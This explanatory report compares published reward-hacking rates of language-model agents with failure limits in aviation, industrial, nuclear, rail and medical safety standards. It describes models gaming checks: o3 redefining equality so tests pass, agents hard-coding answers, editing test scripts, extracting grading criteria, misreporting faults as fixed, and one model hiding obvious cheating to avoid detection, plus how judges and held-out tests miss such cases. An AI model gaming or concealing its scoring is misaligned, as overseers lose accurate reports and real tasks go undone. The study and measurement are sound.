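# Reward Hacking and Failure Rates of Language Models Compared with the Reliability Required of Safety-Critical Systems

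## What reward hacking is and how failures are counted

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, such as altering a test instead of solving the task. Researchers have found language models doing this on anywhere from a fraction of a percent to tens of percent of tasks. Engineers who build flight controls, medical devices or protection systems for power and water plants design for much lower failure rates. The lowest rate anyone can claim for a safety system that runs continuously is one dangerous failure per billion hours, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE.

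The failure rates of language models cannot be compared directly with those required of safety-critical systems, because a share of tasks is a different quantity from a count per hour. Many cases of reward hacking also harm nobody, and some failures counted in model tests would not worry a safety engineer.

### Training against a score

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then usually add reinforcement learning. Roughly, the model attempts a task many times, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.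 Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores highly.

The number can come from a "reward model", which learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of answers. It can also come from an automatic checker. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers use such checkers in mathematics and coding, where a program can test the outcome.

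In both cases the score, R, stands in for what the developer wants, V. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of code), which stands in for code that works. Training raises the expected value of R, but it raises V only to the extent that the two move together. The training software cannot distinguish an attempt with a high R and a low V from a good one.

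Rogero recounts two early cases. In one, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race. In the other, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge thought it was holding the ball. In a 2026 case, OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to bring up goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI used some of those answers to train later models. The mechanism is the same as in the earlier cases, though few people would call it cheating. Relying on human judges does not solve the problem either. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, cites evidence that training on human feedback can make models more persuasive, so that evaluators accept wrong answers more often.

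A model that only writes text has fewer ways to interfere with its score than an agent, which is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools, such as running code or setting controls. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, the result is added to the model's text, and the model writes its next command. An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that the ability to run code gives an agent many new opportunities to solve a task in unintended ways. For example, an agent that can edit files can sometimes edit the file that holds the test.

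*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, contains a clear example. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast numerical routine, and a scoring program would compare the routine's output with the correct one. The model redefined the "equals" operation so that every comparison came out true. Its routine computed nothing and therefore took about zero milliseconds.

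METR notes in a footnote that a model under evaluation receives no reward, because its score is not used to update its weights. METR did not observe the models' training, but it infers that a model that cheats in an evaluation learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried the habit over to tests that resemble the training tasks. If METR is right, the absence of a reward in real use does not protect against cheating, and the risk depends on how closely the job resembles the training tasks. The 2025 survey also allows for another route, in which a model adapts to feedback within a single long interaction while its weights stay fixed.

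### Reward hacking, mistakes, hallucinations and refusals

Later sections return to this invented example. At a water plant, a pump keeps a holding tank from filling up. An alarm sounds when the water passes 3 metres, and the tank overflows at 4. The pump is wearing out, so the alarm keeps sounding. The operators tell an agent to keep the alarm count low and give it tools to read the sensors, change alarm settings, start a standby pump and order repairs. The agent raises the alarm threshold to 3.9 metres. The alarm count falls almost to zero, but the pump is still worn.

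Changing the threshold exploits the gap between the alarm count and the state of the pump. The agent could also have failed in ways that do not exploit this gap. It could have made an honest mistake, such as misreading the sensors and ordering a repair to the wrong pump. It could have hallucinated, reporting a repair that never took place because such a report was a plausible thing to write next. Or it could have refused to touch the controls.

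Reward hacking and honest failure can be hard to tell apart from outside. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, scripted three episodes of a clerical task in which an agent must match six orders to their delivery records. The score is the fraction of listed orders marked complete. All three episodes ended with a perfect score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5. In the first, the agent worked through all six orders and got three wrong. In the second, it matched three and marked all six complete. In the third, it matched three and deleted the rest from the list. Kezendirane separates the episodes by undoing the suspect action and recomputing the score. The honest failure keeps its 1.0, while the episodes with false marks or deleted orders drop to 0.5. At the water plant, the same check would mean putting the threshold back to 3 metres and counting how often the level passes it.

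This check covers only behaviour, and Kezendirane concedes that it cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Sometimes there is other evidence. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were in line with what the user wanted. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, leave the model's intent out of their definition. A model cheats, they say, when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that spoils the measurement. That definition seems right for a comparison with safety engineering, because the tank overflows whatever the agent intended.

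Some cases are hard to classify, and the choice affects published failure rates. In one METR task, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were somewhere on the machine and wrote code to read them. This was both a hallucination and an attempt to cheat, and METR counted it as reward hacking. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 tasks in which agents repair broken online services, includes a task rigged so that the fault came back about once a second. In 11 of 17 episodes, the agent reported the fault resolved after running a test that succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned. These reports look like lies, but the agent was overconfident because it had checked too little.

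Fu and colleagues also count a refusal as a failure if it persists after three retries. When they had several models judge the same 2,272 episodes for signs of reward hacking, one flagged 15% of them and another flagged 68%, so a single cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing who decided what counted as cheating.

The literature includes cases similar to the water plant. Fu and colleagues report that another benchmark, ITBench, treats an incident as mitigated once its alert clears. An agent could meet that criterion by silencing the alert. Their own checks keep traffic flowing for three minutes after the agent finishes, and also restart the repaired service or repeat the fault's trigger. They count it as an exploit when an agent deliberately substitutes a temporary recovery for a lasting fix.

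### Failures per what?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a stated amount of exposure. IISE's *Z94.16*, an industrial engineers' glossary, defines the observed rate as failures over total observed time, under stated conditions. Model evaluators mostly divide by tasks, or more precisely by episodes, since they often run the same task many times. Studies of everyday use tend to divide by sessions, which are continuous stretches of work with a user. Safety engineers divide by hours when a function runs all the time, as a flight control does, and by demands when it is needed only when something goes wrong. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function does not work when called upon.

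Some invented figures for the plant show how much the choice matters. Over 1,000 hours the agent works through 200 tasks in 50 sessions. In one task it raises the threshold, and nobody notices for some days. The water passes 3 metres on 20 occasions in that time, and on 4 of them the alarm does not sound.

| What someone counts | Failures | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking per task | 1 | 200 tasks | 0.5% |
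| Reward hacking per session | 1 | 50 sessions | 2% |
| Silent alarms per demand | 4 | 20 demands | 20% |
| Silent alarms per hour | 4 | 1,000 hours | 0.004 |

All four rows describe the same events. The numerator changes along with the denominator because one changed setting disables every alarm that should follow until someone reverses it. An evaluator who reports 0.5% and a safety engineer who reports 20% would both be correct. No fixed factor converts one rate to the other, because the ratio between them depends on how long the change lasts and how often the water rises.

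The table is also based on the assumption that a silent alarm is the kind of failure to worry about. A dangerous failure can lead to harm, while a safe failure leaves the system in a safe state. *Safe failure*, a definition from the functional-safety firm exida, includes a shutdown when no hazard is present. Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on the surrounding system. IADC Lexicon's *Dangerous Failure*, which reproduces a definition from an international technical report, ties the term to a particular safety action and calls it irrelevant for an individual item on the shelf. If the agent refuses to change any settings, the alarm keeps sounding and an operator comes to look, so the refusal is safe. The same refusal is dangerous if the agent's job is to start the standby pump when the water rises.

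A benchmark tests a language model outside any particular system, so the failure rate mixes failures that would be dangerous in some systems with failures that would be harmless in any. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) similarly criticizes average success rates for counting a formatting error the same as deleting files. The paper keeps its safety measure out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average.

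### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers also distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures, and reward hacking is mostly systematic. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) takes its definitions from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure, such as the worn pump, results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design or the way people work, and only a change to the design, procedures or documentation can remove it. This category includes software bugs, which IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* describes as faults that exist from the start and produce a failure when the input data activate them.

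Systematic failures can look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive at unpredictable times. If the triggers come at a steady frequency, the failures have a rate that testers can estimate. The estimate holds only for the operational profile in which they made it, meaning the mix of situations, with their frequencies, that the system meets in real use. If the system moves to a plant where the trigger is more common, the old estimate no longer applies. Schäbe, writing about hardware, states that nobody has modelled systematic failures with probabilities because nobody knows how. That seems too strong for software, and it is hard to reconcile with Schäbe's own account of random triggers.

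Reward hacking fits the description of a systematic failure well. The fault at the water plant lies in the specification, which targeted the number of alarms although the operators cared about the water level, and in the model, whose training had rewarded such shortcuts. The fault recurs when the same conditions do. METR found o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs across one broad set of tasks and in every run of one task from another set. Replacing the pump would fix a pump failure, but replacing the agent with a fresh copy of the same model would leave the fault in place.

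The fit is imperfect because a language model picks its words partly by chance and may cheat in one episode but not in the next under identical conditions. Ordinary task failures also depend partly on chance and partly on the task. In Incident-Arena, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its episodes. If every task had been equally hard and chance alone had decided each attempt, its pass^3, the share of tasks on which three independent attempts all succeed, would be 0.59³, or about 21%. Fu and colleagues report a pass^3 of 41%, which is higher because the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The model passed three of the twenty tasks on all 15 attempts and four of them on none. Its average failure rate, which is also 41%, therefore largely reflects near-certain failure on some tasks and a very low chance of failure on others.

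Unlike most bugs, reward hacking also makes the system's records look better. The alarm log shows trouble when the pump wears out, but it shows an apparent improvement when the agent raises the alarm threshold. In the invented figures, the water passed 3 metres 20 times and the alarm sounded 16 times. Operators working from the log would count 16 demands, all answered, and calculate a failure rate of zero, when the true rate is 4 out of 20. Collecting more log data would not help, because every further silent alarm would also be missing, and after a long period with few alarms the operators might check the tank less often. A second level gauge, wired to a recorder that the agent has no tool to change, would have recorded all 20 events.

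## The failure rates that aviation, medicine and infrastructure require

Safety regulators set lower acceptable rates for failures with worse results. The best-known figures are for large passenger aircraft and come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which engineers usually call AC 25.1309-1B. The figures apply to "failure conditions", meaning effects on the aircraft or on people, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever mix of broken parts and human errors causes them.

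| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability in words | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
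| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit for catastrophic conditions is one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *CS-25 Amendment 24* has the same limits for the three most severe classes. The binding US rule states these limits only in words. The numbers are guidelines for manufacturers who show compliance by calculation, and the FAA does not always regard meeting them as sufficient evidence.

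The rate is an average over a whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the lifetimes of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each (60 million hours in total), a condition at 10⁻⁵ per hour would occur 600 times, less than once per aircraft. At 10⁻⁷ it would occur 6 times in the whole fleet, and at 10⁻⁹ the expected number is 0.06. The last figure fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition that nobody expects to see in the entire life of the type.

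The FAA can accept a calculated failure rate somewhat above its limit, such as 3 × 10⁻⁹, because failure data for components are rarely precise. But if a failure matters only during landing, the manufacturer cannot average the risk over a ten-hour flight, and the limit applies to each landing. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that acts only at critical moments.

### Where one in a billion comes from

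The figure goes back to the Concorde standard. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They reasoned that all such hazards together should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours in a new aircraft, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The standard set no numerical limit for individual catastrophic conditions.

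That number came later, and for convenience. Nobody could say whether an aircraft met the total until engineers had analysed every system on it, which the regulators found impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

- 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 10% due to systems = 10⁻⁷ per hour
- 10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

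EASA follows the same steps and concedes that the count of 100 is arbitrary. The FAA adopted the British values in 1982 and has kept them since.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. Secondary accounts tend to omit this distinction. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the FAA target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The derivation also depends heavily on a guess about how many catastrophic conditions an aircraft has. If there were 1,000 and each one just met the limit, the total would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, the accident rate from all causes that the British regulators started with. In exceptional cases, when 10⁻⁹ is not practicable for some condition, EASA allows a manufacturer to use well-proven design methods and show that all the catastrophic conditions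 add up to about 10⁻⁷.

The FAA says it has seen no reason to change these values because aircraft that meet them have been acceptably safe in service. It also warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not accepted if experience shows that the condition can occur. The safety record is a reasonable defence of the values when they are combined with aviation's design rules, but it does not justify using 10⁻⁹ for another technology without those rules. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA does plan to extend the 10⁻⁹ value to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

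### No single failure may be catastrophic

The most important design rule requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA lets a manufacturer dismiss a single failure only when any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it would not happen, and it forbids probabilistic arguments for that conclusion. Even proof that a language model makes a certain unsafe move less than once in a billion hours would therefore not permit a design in which one such move brings down the aircraft.

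The rule also explains how engineers arrive at such small failure rates, which they hardly ever observe directly. They multiply the failure probabilities of independent parts. If two independent channels each fail about once in 30,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is roughly (3.3 × 10⁻⁵)², or about one in a billion. This is valid only if the channels are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once, makes the result meaningless. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include fire, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in the requirements. Two channels built to the same wrong specification will fail together, and two copies of one language model probably would too.

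The FAA has a separate rule for latent failures, which are failures that nobody detects when they occur. A latent failure does no harm until something else breaks, but until then the aircraft flies with less protection than its crew believes. If two failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the chance that the hidden one is already present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. In an FAA example, a part fails unnoticed at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has failed is up to 0.004. Multiplying this by the chance of the other failure on the same flight, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, gives 10⁻⁹. The design still does not comply, because 0.004 is four times the limit for the hidden failure.

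The raised alarm threshold at the invented water plant is a latent failure in this sense. The agent made the change once in 1,000 hours. Suppose the change stayed in place for three days. Multiplying the hourly rate by 72 hours gives 0.072, which is 72 times the FAA's limit. At that rate of cheating, someone would have to discover each change within an hour to keep the product within the limit.

### Safety integrity levels

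Outside aviation, the most widely used required failure rates come from the standard IEC 61508, which applies to safety functions. A 2022 presentation by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The sensor, the logic and the valve are all part of the safety function. Each safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), and level 4 is the most demanding.

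Failure is measured per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, which HSE describes as low-demand mode, and per hour for all others.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction in low-demand mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
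| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. If a function has to act once a year and fails one time in ten, the harm occurs about once in ten years, or around 10⁻⁵ times per hour.

Engineers use the last column, the reciprocal of the probability of failure on demand, to choose a level. In IEC's example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years if nothing guarded against it. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80, which lies in the SIL 1 band, would cut that to one death about every 800 years. Whether that rate is low enough is a judgement about what society will tolerate. Engineers then choose the level needed to reduce the unprotected risk to a tolerable one, after accounting for other safeguards.

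Some secondary accounts misquote the bands. SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁴, but Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as 10⁻⁵, which is the bottom edge of the band. A function that fails on 5 demands in 100,000 qualifies for SIL 4, although its failure probability is five times their limit. HSE's guidance gives 10⁻⁶ as the lowest failure probability that can be claimed under the standard in low-demand mode, while IEC's own bands stop at a risk reduction of 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. The discrepancy may be because the HSE page dates from a time when parts of the standard were still in draft.

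According to HSE, nobody can claim a failure rate better than 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that is not built as a safety system. HSE assumes that a human operator responding to an alarm fails once in ten demands, or once in a hundred at best if the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If the figure claimed for an alarm and its operator together is better than one in ten, the two become a safety function and need their own SIL.

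These figures matter a good deal for language models, because the target depends on what the model replaces. A model that missed 5% of alarms would do better than HSE's typical operator, but it would be 500 times worse than the SIL 4 limit. The alarm at the water plant, which stayed silent on 4 of 20 occasions, fails even the operator's standard. The water rises there far more than once a year, so the hourly scale applies. If every silent alarm counts as a dangerous failure, 0.004 per hour is 400 times the upper limit of SIL 1. (FAA takes a different line on people. It considers numbers for crew error infeasible, and asks instead whether the crew would notice the problem and have time to deal with it.)

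To reach a given SIL, engineers must meet a numerical target and, to limit systematic failures, follow prescribed methods for specifying, writing, testing and modifying the software. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but more complex systems forced them to pay attention to systematic failures, which is why the levels exist. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases, changes after commissioning in 20%, and design and implementation in 15%. The percentages are rough because there were so few incidents, but the first two causes would both apply to the water plant, where the operators specified the wrong target and the agent then changed a setting on a working system. A SIL applies to a whole function, so a certificate for one component does not establish it,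 and the phrase "a SIL 3 language model" would not mean much.

### Nuclear plants, railways and cars

Other industries have similar numerical targets, but for different kinds of failure. International guidance for nuclear power sets a target of less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation at existing plants and per 100,000 years at new ones. These rates are about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. They cover a whole plant and every cause of core damage, so they are not the limits for any single protection function.

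European Union railway rules set a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for technical failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, or 10⁻⁷ if the accident would affect only a few people. For cars, ISO 26262 has four levels, from A to D. At level D, which covers functions such as steering and braking, the rate of random hardware failures that violate a safety goal must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. This limit doesn't cover software faults, which car makers address by following rules for software development.

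Engineers borrow from one another's standards, and ISO 26262 is an adaptation of IEC 61508, so the agreement around 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ isn't independent confirmation that these are the right numbers.

### Medical devices

Medicine has no single required failure rate equivalent to aviation's 10⁻⁹. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk, estimates the risk of each hazard, reduces it, and evaluates the remaining risk. If that risk exceeds the criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, it may still be acceptable when the medical benefit outweighs it. A fixed number would suit medical devices poorly because patients and doctors accept much greater risks from a device that keeps someone alive than from a thermometer.

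The companion standard for software, IEC 62304, avoids probability in another way. Manufacturers classify software by assuming that it will fail (a failure probability of 100%) and asking what harm could follow. Software that could not lead to an unacceptable risk is in class A. Software that could contribute to a non-serious injury is in class B, and software that could contribute to death or serious injury is in class C. The class determines how much documentation, design work and testing the developers must do. Safeguards outside the software can lower its class. For instance, if an infusion pump's software could order a fatal dose, a separate mechanical limiter that held the flow to a safe rate might move the software to a lower class.

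The manufacturer of a medical language model with a 1% failure rate therefore has to argue that the harm from those failures is acceptable for a particular use and with particular safeguards, because the rate alone does not decide whether the model passes. This gives manufacturers more discretion than the aviation table does, but it makes devices harder to compare, since manufacturers may set different limits on acceptable harm.

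### Availability is a different quantity

The well-known reliability targets for power grids and computer networks measure availability, the share of time a service works when people want it, rather than safety. "Five nines" means that a service works 99.999% of the time, which leaves about five minutes of downtime a year. Planners of the North American grid commonly aim for enough generating capacity that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day in ten years.

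Availability does not measure how often a system fails or whether its failures are dangerous. One outage of 315 seconds a year and 315 outages of one second each both amount to five nines. A relay that disconnects a healthy power line by mistake reduces availability but may hurt nobody, whereas one that leaves a faulty line connected may keep the power on as equipment burns. At the water plant, the alarm software ran without a break while the threshold stood at 3.9 metres, so an uptime monitor would have recorded 100% availability.

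Safety and availability can also conflict. Shutting a machine down is often the easiest way to make it safe, but each unnecessary shutdown reduces availability. An operator under pressure to keep uptime high has a reason to raise the threshold for shutting down, and an agent scored on uptime would have the same incentive.

"Availability" can cause confusion because HSE also uses it for a safety function's readiness to act when something goes wrong, expressed as a probability of failure on demand. In that sense, five nines would be a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the lowest in the SIL 4 range. The meaning of five nines therefore depends on whether the figure describes a service or the function that protects people from it.

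### Software gets a process instead of a probability

Aviation software has no failure rate of its own, even when a mistake in it could cause a crash. The FAA explains that engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and still can for simple systems, but a complex system may have too many states to list or need too many tests to run. Software faults are also systematic, so there are no wear data from which to calculate a rate. Demonstrating a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ by testing would take far longer than any development programme lasts.

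The FAA calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an "error". It does not count errors as failures, though errors can cause them. A catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable whatever its cause, but the calculation that produces 10⁻⁹ mostly adds up failures of physical parts. The FAA addresses errors through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct them, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

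For software, the accepted method is DO-178C, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA. Its five levels correspond to the FAA's five classes. RTCA states that a level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use levels as hardware failure rates.

| Level | Worst condition the software could cause | Objectives to meet | Objectives checked by someone independent | What the tests must exercise |
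|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No coverage of the code's structure |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

At level A, developers write down the requirements and refine them until a programmer can turn them into code. They link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link every piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that has no requirement. They also check any instructions the compiler added that do not correspond to the source code. For many of the objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

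The rule about conditions is the best-known part of level A. Suppose a program starts a pump if the water is high or an operator presses a button, provided that the power is on. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. The tests need to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four well-chosen tests are enough:

| Water high | Button pressed | Power on | Pump starts |
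|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

The first two rows differ only in the water level, the second and third only in the button, and the first and last only in the power. If a programmer had forgotten to check the power, the last test would reveal it.

A language model whose failure could be catastrophic would face both kinds of requirement. The system containing it would have to meet the 10⁻⁹ limit and the rule against single failures, and the model, as software, would have to satisfy level A. A very low rate of cheating in tests would not be enough to meet either requirement. Some regulators are writing separate rules for AI, partly because the existing process suits it badly. The code that runs a model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers and contains few decisions, so a modest set of tests could cover all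 of the code but exercise almost none of the model's behaviour. That behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

Even perfect tracing would not have prevented the failure at the water plant, because the requirement itself was wrong. The FAA expects developers to validate that their requirements are complete and correct before they verify that the design meets them. At the plant, someone would have had to ask, before switching on the agent, whether the alarm count could be low while the tank was full.

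## How often models exploit their scoring in tests

Published rates of reward hacking in tests range from 0% to 100%. Models differ, but much of this range comes from differences in the tasks and in how evaluators define and detect cheating. Researchers also designed many of the tests to provoke cheating, so most of these rates are poor estimates of how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

### How evaluators detect cheating

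If an agent hard-codes the answers to the visible tests, writing them into its program instead of computing them, it should fail held-out tests, which it never sees. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used held-out tests to check three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent attempted 154 hard programming-contest problems. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten.

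In 14 attempts, the program passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. The researchers read these programs and found that seven were reward hacking and three were heuristics, which use a rule of thumb and solve only some inputs. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or did not handle an unusual case. This method missed three other heuristics, all written by Claude Code, which passed the held-out tests because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. It also missed some attempts in which Claude Code hard-coded so few answers that it failed even the visible tests, which looks like an ordinary failure.

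File-edit detection flags any change to the test files. It flagged six cases, all involving Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted a test file after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, the agent removed the time limit from the testing script, which Gabor and colleagues counted as reward hacking even though the final program was correct. The check missed every hard-coded answer, because an agent can hard-code answers without changing the test files.

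Evaluators also use a second language model as a judge, which reads the agent's code or its full transcript. GPT-5 judged 308 of the submissions, 12 of which human reviewers classed as reward hacking. It missed two of the 12 (16.7%) and wrongly flagged three of the rest (1%). Gabor and colleagues note that METR's own judge had the same miss rate on longer, more complicated tasks, but a higher false-alarm rate of 4.6%. Judges can also disagree widely with one another, as the range of 15% to 68% in Incident-Arena showed.

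False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a judge with METR's error rates reads 10,000 runs. If 0.7% of them contain cheating, the judge flags about 58 of the 70 cheats along with about 457 honest runs, so only one flag in nine is correct. If 30% contain cheating, nearly nine flags in ten are correct. This is why evaluators usually have people read the flagged runs before they publish a low rate. Human review removes false alarms but misses cheating in unflagged runs. METR found cheating easy to recognise when the model described its strategy, but in other cases the reviewer had to know the task well and read the code closely.

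Another way to find cheating is to inspect runs with implausibly high scores, as METR did for o3 on tasks without a maximum score. METR then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating and identified far more cases, because many attempts to cheat fail and produce unremarkable scores.

METR also compared its search for high scores with a model judge on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge found four cheating runs and the search found three, including two that the judge also found, for a total of five. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and their formula gives an estimate of 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 cheating runs here. The formula assumes that each method misses runs independently of the other, but blatant cheating is probably easier for both to spot, so the true number may well have been higher.

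A model can also try to hide its cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a run in which the model had a near-perfect result that obviously came from cheating. The model submitted a less suspicious result instead and reasoned explicitly about avoiding detection.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) detects cheating with fixed rules that search a complete log of the agent's commands and file accesses. One rule flags any run in which the agent reads the grader's private files. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. In all three, the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed cheating. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because finding none in 50 is still compatible with missed cheating in about 6% of unflagged runs, which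 is close to the average cheating rate of 6.5% measured in the benchmark's ordinary environment.

### METR's results, 2025 and 2026

METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 date from June 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models, but the figures still show how much the rate of cheating depends on the task. The rate was 0.7% on HCAST, a suite of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, METR found cheating more than 43 times as often, and Gabor and colleagues give the rate as 30.4%.

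METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea of bypassing it in the model's context. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different software around the model. The data cannot separate these explanations. When the operational profile changed from one set of programming tasks to the other, a safety engineer who had only the HCAST figure would have been wrong by a factor of 43.

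Gabor and colleagues report that METR later found cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) across the two suites. This average depends heavily on how many runs come from each suite.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Rogero quotes a much higher rate from the full report, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a suite called MirrorCode. The model used various elaborate methods to get the grading criteria out of the testing software. The figure counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. It is also a poor basis for ranking developers, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

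### Benchmarks for cheating

ImpossibleBench, released in October 2025 by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, provokes cheating directly by making honest success impossible. It uses existing programming problems whose tests have been altered to be wrong or to contradict one another. An agent that passes all the tests must have cheated, so the evaluators don't need a judge to decide whether it did. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 cheated around 0% of the time on contest problems and Claude Sonnet 4 around 5%.

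Gabor and colleagues make two objections to this design. The first is that in many of the recorded cases, the agent corrected a faulty test. It had been told to leave the tests alone, but without that instruction many programmers would have wanted the correction. The second is that the design misses agents that try to cheat and fail.

Most problems in EvilGenie can be solved honestly. On the 145 well-specified problems, Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of attempts and Claude Code in 2.1%. Gemini CLI never hard-coded an answer but edited the testing script in one attempt (0.7%). On the other nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. For example, one problem allowed any positive integer as the answer for a certain input, but the test accepted only 20250126. On these nine, Codex hard-coded answers in 44% of attempts, Claude Code in 33% and Gemini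 CLI in 22%.

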